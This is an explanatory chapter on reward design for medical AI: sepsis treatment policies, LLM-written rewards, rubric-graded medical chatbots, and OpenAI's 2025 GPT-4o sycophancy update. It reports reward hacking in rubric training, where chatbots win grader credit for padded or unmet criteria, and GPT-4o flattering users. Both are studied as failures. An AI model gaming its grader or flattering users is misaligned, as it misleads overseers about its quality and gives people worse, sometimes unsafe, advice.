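The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), so the total runs from 0 to 24, and lower is better. Doctors can update the score throughout a stay, so a reward based on it can reflect each stage of treatment.

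A hypothetical patient arrives with a SOFA score of 10 and survives. A simple stepwise reward adds 1 point for each point the score falls and subtracts 1 point for each point it rises.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA score at end of day | 8 | 9 | 6 | 4 | |
| Survival-only reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | +100 | 100 |
| Stepwise SOFA reward | +2 | −1 | +3 | +2 | 6 |

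Unlike the survival reward, the SOFA reward can show that something went wrong on day 2. But without discounting, its return is just the first score minus the last. If the patient had left intensive care on day 4 and died a month later, the SOFA return would still be 6, while a reward for long-term survival would give −100.

The two rewards can therefore rank treatments in opposite orders. For example, generous fluids might improve the SOFA score quickly but strain the organs later, while cautious fluids might improve it more slowly.

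| Treatment | Average SOFA change | Patients who survive | SOFA return | Expected survival return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous fluids | 10 to 4 | 70% | 6 | 40 |
| Cautious fluids | 10 to 6 | 80% | 4 | 60 |

These figures are invented, but doctors know the problem well. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) write in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that doctors often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, although this may harm the organs and reduce survival. They add that experienced doctors frequently remind junior colleagues that making the numbers look good may not be the best treatment.

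### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues built the best-known sepsis policy, the AI Clinician, in 2018. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they trained it on 17,083 patients' records, divided into four-hour blocks. For each block, the system assigned the patient to one of 750 states and suggested doses of fluid and noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor for septic shock.

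The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. Komorowski and colleagues chose it because long-term survival is what matters to patients. They also pointed to trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival.

In 2019 Jeter and colleagues published a critique, which Komorowski and colleagues answered point by point. One objection was that a reward for survival gives no direct credit for preventing dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors try to do, usually by aiming for at least 65 mmHg. The critics also favoured a system that reacts quickly when pressure falls, which four-hour blocks don't allow. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse, but replied that nobody knew the best blood pressure target and that it probably differed between patients.

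A more serious objection concerned the evidence that the policy would save lives. The researchers had estimated its value with weighted importance sampling, which reuses the records of past patients. This method gives the most weight to patients whose doctors chose the treatment the policy would have chosen, and none to patients whose treatment the policy would never choose.

Suppose 40 of 100 patients received neither drug and 38 of them survived, while the other 60 received drugs and 39 survived. Overall, 77 percent survived. A policy of never giving drugs matches the treatment of only the first 40 patients, so its estimated survival rate is 95 percent. The policy looks better than the doctors' treatment because the doctors gave no drugs to the healthiest patients.

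Jeter and colleagues found this bias in their own experiment, where a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the AI Clinician couldn't be exploiting the same bias, because on average it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also noted that Jeter's group had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs.

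The reply shows that the AI Clinician didn't score well simply by withholding drugs, but it doesn't rule out subtler forms of the bias, because doctors also choose doses for reasons that aren't recorded. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their estimates could be biased, and described the system as a proof of concept that was far from ready to recommend doses for patients.

### Rewards written by a language model

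Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, tried to get more frequent feedback than survival provides without writing each reward by hand. They applied their method, medR, to sepsis, to ventilator settings and to kidney replacement therapy, in which a machine filters the blood. It has three steps:

1. A language model reads statistics about each measurement, such as how often it is missing and how closely it tracks deaths, and picks the most useful ones. Clinicians check the choices. For sepsis these were SOFA, blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate and base excess (the last two are blood tests).
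2. The model writes 20 candidate rewards. Each has a health score Φ, which counts old measurements for less and shrinks as the stay gets longer, and a cost for treatment.
3. A program tests the candidates on patient records and picks the best compromise between three aims. High returns should go with survival and stable SOFA scores, with recent measurements, and with improvement on low doses.

The formula for the first of these tests gives a patient credit for every hour in which SOFA stays within 2 points of its value at admission, in either direction. A patient who improves from 12 to 4 therefore loses credit that a patient who stays at 12 would keep. Xu and colleagues say the test is about increases in SOFA, so this may only be a notation error.

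The reward for each step is

reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − treatment cost

The first two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, but they are not added to a reward for the outcome. Xu and colleagues left survival out of the reward because they think it is too noisy to learn from, and used it only to choose between candidates. The health terms from successive steps cancel as before, so for patients who start in the same state, the return depends only on the final health score, the length of the stay and the cost of treatment.

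The size of the treatment penalty is crucial. Xu and colleagues give a sample reward for sepsis in which the health score can't exceed 1 and each hour on middle doses of both drugs subtracts 0.25. Five such hours subtract about 1.2 after discounting, which is more than any improvement in health can add. A patient who recovers fully after five hours of treatment therefore has a lower return than an identical patient who receives no drugs and dies.

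This is the same kind of fault as a driving reward that ranks a crash above a parked car, and finding it takes just as little arithmetic. The rewards used in the experiments may have differed from the sample, and the training method limits the harm by favouring doses that doctors actually gave. But Xu and colleagues report as a strength that medR's policies tended to use lower doses than policies trained on hand-written rewards, and an excessive penalty on treatment would also lower doses.

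### Results without treating patients

Xu and colleagues tested the policies on records of 7,501 sepsis patients, 2,168 patients on ventilators and 857 patients receiving kidney replacement therapy, keeping some patients out of training. They used weighted importance sampling, as the AI Clinician's designers had. To compare policies trained on different rewards, they scored them all with a separate reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

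| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Kidney replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' treatment | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained on survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on stepwise measures | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Trained on both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The paper's headline figures are improvements of 77, 67 and 60 percent over the doctors. But medR's lead over the best hand-written reward for each task is much smaller. The confidence intervals are clearly separate only for ventilation. They overlap by about half their width for sepsis and almost completely for kidney replacement.

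The doctors' low scores could mean that the doctors treated patients badly, or that the DeepSeek-R1 reward leaves out much of what they were trying to achieve. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. Asking doctors to rank patient histories would have helped, but Xu and colleagues don't report doing so.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often each policy agreed with the doctors of patients who survived. For sepsis, medR's policy chose the same pair of doses 27.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for the policy trained on stepwise measures. The difference is tiny, and even a larger one would be weak evidence. As they argue, patients can survive poor treatment, so agreeing with a survivor's doctor doesn't show that a dose was right.

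### Weights as value judgements

In *Beyond Prediction*, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) report that hospital rewards usually combine short-term terms, based on scores of how ill the patient is, with long-term terms based on survival. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give each. In September 2026, Zhao argued in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that these weights reflect judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs, and that researchers should state those judgements openly.

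Even choosing when to count survivors involves such a judgement. Komorowski and colleagues counted them after 90 days, because early improvement can hide later harm. For their survival-only comparison, Xu and colleagues counted patients who left intensive care alive, arguing that a policy shouldn't be penalised for a death 60 days after discharge. Both choices are reasonable, but they can favour different treatments.

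Zhao also wants researchers to treat sensitivity to the reward definition as a primary analysis, not a minor extra. The fluid example shows what this involves. If a reward adds w points for each point that SOFA falls, the expected returns are

- generous fluids: 40 + 6w
- cautious fluids: 60 + 4w

Cautious fluids rank higher if w, the weight on each SOFA point, is below 10, and generous fluids rank higher if it is above 10. Each percentage point of survival is worth 2 points of reward, so at w = 10 one SOFA point is worth as much as 5 percentage points of survival. A doctor who has never seen a reward function can judge whether that is too much. If a paper reported results only for w = 12, readers would not see that the ranking depends on this judgment.

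Zhao concludes that if small changes in the weights lead to very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the specification rather than the best policy. Because the paper is a review, Zhao argues for this practice but does not test it.

### Penalties that a policy can afford

Some patients should never receive certain treatments, such as a drug that would cause a severe allergic reaction. Zhao argues that a large negative reward isn't enough to exclude these treatments, because other rewards can outweigh it during optimisation.

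Suppose the reward gives 100 for survival, −100 for death and −50 for using the forbidden drug. If the policy estimates that the drug would raise the chance of survival from 60 to 90 percent, giving it adds 0.3 × 200 = 60 points to the expected reward and the penalty subtracts 50, so the policy gives the drug. The estimate could easily be wrong, because doctors rarely give a drug to patients who are allergic to it, so the records contain few such cases.

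Raising the penalty to 1,000 solves this problem, because survival can never be worth more than 200 points. In theory, a large enough penalty works for an action that is certain to break a rule, but it is less reliable for one that only might. Suppose a dose has a 2 percent chance of causing a complication that doctors regard as unacceptable, with the same penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty is 20 points. If the policy estimates that the dose raises survival by 15 percentage points, the expected gain is 30 points, so it chooses the dose. Preventing this would take a penalty above 1,500, or above 15,000 if the chance of the complication were 0.2 percent. Penalties of that size can also make learning harder, as they did for the walking robot that stood still.

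Removing a forbidden drug from the list of available actions is safer, because the system then cannot choose it, however large its estimated benefits. The AI Clinician used a limit of this kind, choosing only among doses that doctors gave relatively often. Even so, in 237 of its 750 states, no more than 5 percent of patients had received the dose it recommended.

Every dose carries some risk, so designers can't rule out all risky doses. They can set a maximum average rate of complications and look for the best policy that stays within it. Xu and colleagues present medR's penalty on treatment as equivalent to a limit of this kind. But when designers fix the penalty in advance, it determines the limit, so no doctor decides how much treatment is acceptable. Zhao adds that a limit on the average may not be enough when a single breach is severe. In that case, the system may need to block particular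 actions or leave the decision to a clinician.

### Keeping a record of each decision

Zhao's last requirement is traceability, which means a reader should be able to trace each reward term back to a stakeholder's request and forward to the behaviour it produces. This matters most when a language model writes the reward, because fluent text can hide a disagreement. In medR's sample, a reader could trace the penalty for treatment to the sensible aim of avoiding over-treatment, but is unlikely to find a doctor who said that the penalty for five hours of drugs should outweigh the reward for a patient's recovery.

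A form for such a record has existed since 2022. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document with six sections:

- System details: who runs the system, and when the reward is in use.
- Optimisation intent: the goal, the measures in the reward, the measures that people watch but don't reward, and known failures.
- Institutional interface: who is affected, and how they can contest a decision.
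- Implementation: how the designers built the reward and scaled its terms.
- Evaluation: the tests they ran, and how far the results apply to real use.
- Maintenance: when to review the report, and a log of every change.

The log distinguishes Reward Reports from most AI documentation, which describes a model at one moment. A hospital that raised the weight on SOFA would use it to record the reason and what happened afterwards. Zhao proposes a similar "evidence card" for healthcare that covers the problems above more directly. It lists every reward term, separates absolute limits from penalties, names the people who chose them and requires at least one test with different weights or a different time horizon.

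Most of the evidence that the form is used comes from Gilbert and colleagues themselves. They wrote sample reports on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot (working with its designers), the game-playing system MuZero, film recommendations and traffic control, and set up a public collection that others can add to. The samples show that the form suits very different systems, but none is about a hospital, and they don't show whether filling in the form leads anyone to correct a reward.

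### Copying the oncologist's plan

A reward can avoid weighing one outcome against another by giving credit for doing what a specialist did. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, took this approach in October, using the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. A language model starts with a one-line summary of a patient, has five turns in which to request facts from the record, and must then recommend a first treatment. Another model, GPT-5.2, compares the attempt with the oncologist's documented plan and reasoning. It gives 0 to 5 points each for the information gathered, the choice of drugs and the reasoning:

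reward = (information + drugs + reasoning) / 15 − 0.2 if the format is wrong − 0.4 if there is no recommendation

Training raised a small Llama model's average reward from 0.34 to 0.61 on 142 patients kept out of the training data. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.51 on the same task.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the documented plan may not be the only defensible one, and their judge gives some credit for alternatives. Its instructions describe FOLFOX and CAPOX, two combinations of chemotherapy drugs, as clinically equivalent. But only an exact match can earn 5 points for the choice of drugs, so an equivalent plan loses at least 1 point, or about 0.07 of the final reward. A plan with the right type of treatment but different, non-equivalent drugs gets 2 points. This lowers the reward by 0.2, as much as a formatting error does, even if many oncologists would have chosen those drugs.

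Four oncologists tried the task on 34 of the test cases. They averaged 2.9 out of 5 for their choice of drugs, while the trained model averaged 3.4. The model may plan treatment better than they do, or it may be that competent oncologists often disagree and the model has learned the habits of the doctors who wrote the records. The five-turn limit and an imperfect search tool may also have lowered the oncologists' scores, though the model worked under the same conditions.

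The reward also takes no account of what happened to the patient. If the documented treatment failed, it still earns full marks.

Several oncologists could plan each case independently, which would show where they disagree, and the judge could then accept any plan with enough support. Physician-written rubrics for chat models also avoid a single reference answer, by scoring each answer against a list of criteria. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) assesses critical care physicians' choices using expert ratings of the options on a two-dimensional grid of sepsis treatments, with the highest-rated option counted as the best. A reward built from such ratings could give nearly full credit to a plan that experts consider almost as good as the best one, but they would have to rate a whole grid of treatments for every patient.

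## Medical answers scored by physician-written rubrics

People ask chatbots open-ended medical questions, and most of these have several good answers. A rubric allows for this by listing what an answer should contain or avoid, with points for each item. To turn the rubric into a reward, a grader, usually a second language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A program then adds up the points:

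reward = points from criteria met / total positive points

Criteria for bad content carry negative points, so meeting one lowers the reward. During training, the chatbot writes several answers to the same question and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists readability among the advantages of this method. A physician can check a rubric item by item. But the reward is a weighted sum, like most of the driving rewards, so points for one criterion can make up for missing another.

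### A high score without an ambulance

Suppose a user writes that their father's face is drooping on one side and his speech is slurred, and asks what it could be. These are signs of a stroke, which needs treatment within hours. Answer A says in two sentences that this may be a stroke and tells the user to call an ambulance now. Answer B fills a page with possible causes and hospital tests, then suggests booking a doctor's appointment this week.

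| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Names stroke as a possible cause | 7 | Met | Met |
| Lists other possible causes | 7 | Not met | Met |
| Describes the tests a hospital may run | 6 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends giving aspirin at home | −8 | Not met | Not met |

Answer A earns 17 of the 30 positive points, or 0.57, and answer B earns 20, or 0.67. Training would favour B, although following its advice could leave the father disabled or dead.

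A physician could fix this rubric by making the ambulance advice worth more than 13 points, the total for the two items that only B includes. That is harder in a rubric with 30 criteria, where the minor items together can outweigh almost any single criterion. An answer could also earn all 30 points and still put the ambulance advice in its last line, because the criterion gives credit for the advice wherever it appears.

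### HealthBench and its grader

The main example of physician-written rubrics is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. It involved 262 physicians, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Most of the criteria they wrote apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear, apply to many.

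*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. The rubrics for 3,474 summaries contained 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary. About 85 percent of the criteria were specific to one conversation. Of all the criteria, 70 percent described content to include and 30 percent described content to avoid.

HealthBench checks its grader against the judgments of 186 physicians, who gave 60,896 verdicts on whether answers met the consensus criteria, covering 29,511 cases. It measures agreement with macro-F1, which scores "met" and "not met" separately and averages the two, because a grader could do well on simple agreement by always choosing the more common verdict. If physicians say "met" 80 percent of the time, a grader that always says "met" agrees with them 80 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

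*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that HealthBench's own grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.71 against the physicians' verdicts, while the average physician scored 0.65. The grader therefore agreed with a typical physician at least as closely as another physician did. But this is a modest standard, because physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5 percent of cases.

The check also covers only the 34 consensus criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that different model graders agreed with each other much more on question-specific criteria than on shared ones. This is encouraging, but graders can agree and all be wrong. They may also agree on ordinary answers but disagree on answers from a chatbot trained for weeks to satisfy a grader.

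### Points that only the grader would give

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied the effects of that training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a program-generated collection, so physicians did not write the training reward.

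Each subject had one training run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results. The weak grader matched the panel's majority verdict on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong grader matched it on 92 percent of the criteria in both subjects.

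This design separates grader errors from gaps in the rubric. If the training grader and the panel disagree about the same answer while using the same rubric, the grader has probably made an error. If the panel prefers one answer with the rubric and another without it, the rubric has probably left something out.

To track grader errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the criteria for which the chatbot had just started earning credit. They measured the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. For example, if the chatbot has just started earning credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three models reject the same four, the share is 40 percent.

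| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science questions | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria the whole panel thought the answer had failed. Chatbots twice and nearly five times as large showed a similar rise.

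Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 such errors. In 36 percent, the answer met only part of a requirement, such as naming two symptoms when the criterion asked for three. In 35 percent, the grader gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left unsupported, and in 29 percent it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

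On HealthBench, an outside test, the chatbot trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The weak grader's own scores kept rising, so a practitioner watching only the reward would not have known to stop at step 200. With the strong grader, the chatbot reached 0.316 on HealthBench.

The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They showed the chatbot the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This likelihood correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked at about the same time.

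The panel is an imperfect reference. Its members had macro-F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.81 against about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, and the strong training grader had 0.80. Some of the 15 to 21 percent in the table may therefore be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. The weak grader scored 0.76, and its steep rise is harder to explain that way.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect grader can only apply the criteria it has. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of models compare a chatbot's medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained chatbot on 86 percent of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the version from before training on 78 percent when it didn't.

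The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing a rubric:

| | Test questions, before | Test questions, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
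| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

In the training rubrics, 90 percent of the weight rewarded including something and only 9 percent rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content, probably because it's easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. Training raised the share of criteria for including content that answers met from 28 to 43 percent, but the share of criteria for avoiding problems that they met fell from 52 to 50 percent. Answers became nearly three times as long. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer.

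The declines were smaller on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because its physician-written rubrics are better balanced, at 76 and 23 percent. HealthBench's questions are a more likely cause, because neither the training nor these ratings used its rubrics.

The comparison without a rubric was also slanted toward the researchers' view of quality. They instructed the panel, sensibly, to score a long list containing several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No physician compared the answers.

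Adding a penalty for padding would help only if the grader can detect padding. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The model detected 70 percent of the answers that were too short but only 14 percent of those that were too long.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September, attributes most of the problem to adding up the points. Its researchers edited an untrained chatbot's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as rewording the answer changed it. Like the calculation that compared a crash with a parked car, this check reveals a fault in the reward without any training.

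Their remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which is a condition such as delaying urgent care. An answer that meets this condition loses the group's points, whatever else it contains.

One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorted its 32 criteria into four groups:

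- recognising the emergency: 59 points
- possible causes: 118 points
- expected examinations and tests: 36 points
- clear communication: 20 points

The groups can be too strict. An answer that sends the patient to hospital but omits the instruction not to eat or drink loses all 59 emergency points, the same as an answer that tells the patient to stay at home. The groups can also be too lenient, because the program still adds their points together. An answer that fails only the emergency group earns 174 of 233 points, or 75 percent.

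The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter chatbot on RubricHub's medical questions and tested it on HealthBench. "Coverage" is the chatbot's score on the criteria written for each conversation, and "appropriateness" is its score on the consensus criteria. The training reward used neither set of criteria.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
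| Added up, with more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Added up, with a shorter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Added up, plus a criterion for staying on topic and suiting the user | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary rubric training cut appropriateness by more than half. In one HealthBench case, the user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The chatbot trained the ordinary way, by adding up rubric points, replied with 10,890 characters and met neither consensus criterion, one of which was to avoid a wordy emergency referral. The ProRubric version replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

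Combining the same criteria differently helped, but tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't, which supports the argument against adding up points. However, adding one criterion recovered nearly as much as ProRubric did, which also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics omit important faults. Using both remedies together raised appropriateness to 43.1.

None of these versions matched the untrained chatbot's score of 54.1. A chatbot trained to imitate good answers scored 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Those answers were the best of six attempts by rubric score, so in medicine the rubrics were more useful for choosing examples than as a reward. However, imitation lowered the chatbot's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points.

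Physicians wrote the criteria behind both measures, but a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decided whether the answers met them. Its macro-F1 against physicians' verdicts was 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65. The same model had also written ProRubric's groups. When GPT-5.6-luna graded appropriateness instead, the order was nearly the same. The untrained chatbot scored 33.7 and the one trained on added points scored 14.4. However, ProRubric scored 20.3, slightly below the original criteria in groups (22.4) and one overall score (21.6).

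### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still sums the criterion scores but changes which criteria count. At each training step, a program ignores a random share of the criteria, usually 30 to 50 percent, and scores every answer to the same question on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, therefore earns points only some of the time.

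Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If two criteria ask for the same thing and the program drops each independently with probability 0.5, both disappear only 25 percent of the time. A variant drops similar criteria together, so the requirement disappears 50 percent of the time. At every model size, this variant did better than dropping criteria independently.

The outside measure for medicine was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations with physician-written rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the training grader, applied the rubrics. These are average scores between steps 400 and 600:

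| Chatbot size (parameters) | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

The gains are small, and each result comes from one training run. The 8-billion-parameter chatbot gained 7 points on science questions, where the rubrics came from survey articles. Dropping 60 percent of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than keeping them all.

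Dropout mainly slows the decline late in training. The largest chatbot's best medical score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped, so stopping near step 240 without dropout would have worked about as well. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the stronger grader costs 20 times as much as the training grader.

Dropout also can't supply a missing criterion, so if a rubric doesn't cover padding, no random part of it will either. The outside measure is better protected because physicians wrote its rubrics separately, but no physician read the trained chatbot's answers in this study or the ProRubric study.

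### Why a physician's judgement should count

Using physicians' criteria assumes that their judgement should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons it might. The paper is about annotators, the people who rate chatbot answers, but the distinction applies equally well to people who write rubrics.

| Role of the annotator | Whom to choose | What to do when they disagree |
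|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designer | People who judge as the designer would | Let the designer decide, and treat the rest as error |
| Evidence of facts | People with relevant expertise | Look for the right answer, for example by majority vote |
| Holder of authority | A random or representative group of the public | Use a fair procedure, and keep the dissenters |

Under the extension model, annotators save the designer time. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, and favoured annotators who agreed with its researchers. A designer who treats physicians this way can overrule them whenever they disagree with the designer, which makes little sense if the designer hired them for knowledge the designer lacks.

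Coyne illustrates the evidence model with the question of whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medicine. That question has a right answer, and designers have no special ability to find it. If three physicians are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. The gain shrinks if they all learned the same mistaken rule.

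Annotators' judgments can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for example about whether an answer is offensive. Disagreement is then part of the finding, so Coyne recommends recording the share of annotators on each side instead of only the majority's view.

Under the authority model, people's judgements count because of who they represent, and the designer must agree to follow them. Coyne applies this model to questions that reasonable people persistently disagree about. Physicians fit this model poorly because they are not a representative sample of patients.

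Medical rubrics mix these kinds of question. In the stroke example, whether the symptoms need an ambulance is a question of fact. How readily a chatbot should send people with milder symptoms to hospital also depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for each emergency caught in time. Coyne recommends separating such questions and collecting judgements on each with a suitable method.

Physicians' disagreements in HealthBench also seem to have mixed causes. The HealthBench paper attributes them to ambiguous criteria and conversations, and to differences in specialty, risk tolerance and communication style, among other causes. A majority vote treats these causes alike. If a practitioner asks two physicians why they disagree and the dispute is about a dose, a specialist can probably settle it. If it is about how much risk to accept, more physicians won't settle it, and the practitioner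 should ask patients too.

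## The 2025 ChatGPT update that testers found slightly off

Asking patients or users for their views can improve a reward, but people may like an answer that doesn't help them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, using a reward that included users' ratings of its answers. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company released it because the measurements looked good, then withdrew it within days.

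In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week after the release, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May 2025, it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which gave more detail on the training and the checks.

### Adding users' ratings to the reward

OpenAI trains a chat model to imitate good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

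The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Someone who asks about a business plan may press thumbs-up because the answer praised the plan, months before finding out whether the plan works.

Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For example, suppose a user asks whether to quit their job and sell homemade candles. A candid answer explains the risks, and a flattering one calls the idea brilliant. The designer adds two reasonable terms to the main signal, one for the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and one for how personal the answer feels.

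| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal (weight 1) | 8 | 6 |
| Predicted thumbs-up (weight 0.3) | 4 | 8 |
| Personal feel (weight 0.3) | 4 | 7 |
| **Total with main signal only** | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| **Total with thumbs-up added** | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| **Total with personal feel added** | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| **Total with both added** | 10.4 | 10.5 |

The candid answer still scores higher when either new term is added alone, so a designer who tested the terms one at a time would find nothing wrong. When both are added, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and training starts to favour flattery even though the main signal and its weight are unchanged.

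OpenAI has not published its real signals or weights. Some other changes, such as those to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, may not have been reward terms. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, also report that the company's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*.

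Approval is a proxy for helpfulness, so Goodhart's law applies to it. The clearest evidence that the two can diverge comes from a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who read about conflicts or discussed their own with a chatbot. A single sycophantic exchange made people up to 28 percent less willing to apologise or resolve the conflict, yet they consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbot. A reward based on their ratings would therefore favour the chatbot that made them less willing to resolve conflicts.

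### What the checks could detect

OpenAI used four kinds of check before releasing an update:

| Check | What it covered | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Any fault that had no test, including sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Harm to ordinary users from too much agreement |
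| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between two answers, and usage | Faults that users enjoy |
| Hands-on review by expert testers | How the model behaves in open conversation | How common a fault is, and what causes it |

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the trial seemed to like the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that these users were more likely to come back to it daily, and that how often people returned daily had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

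The trial was a weak check on this reward because it measured much the same thing that the new signal rewarded. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers help. The weak grader's scores for the medical chatbot were misleading for the same reason.

The expert testers were better placed to notice flattery because they were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy, and they could follow up anything that seemed strange. But they gave impressions instead of a score. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off.

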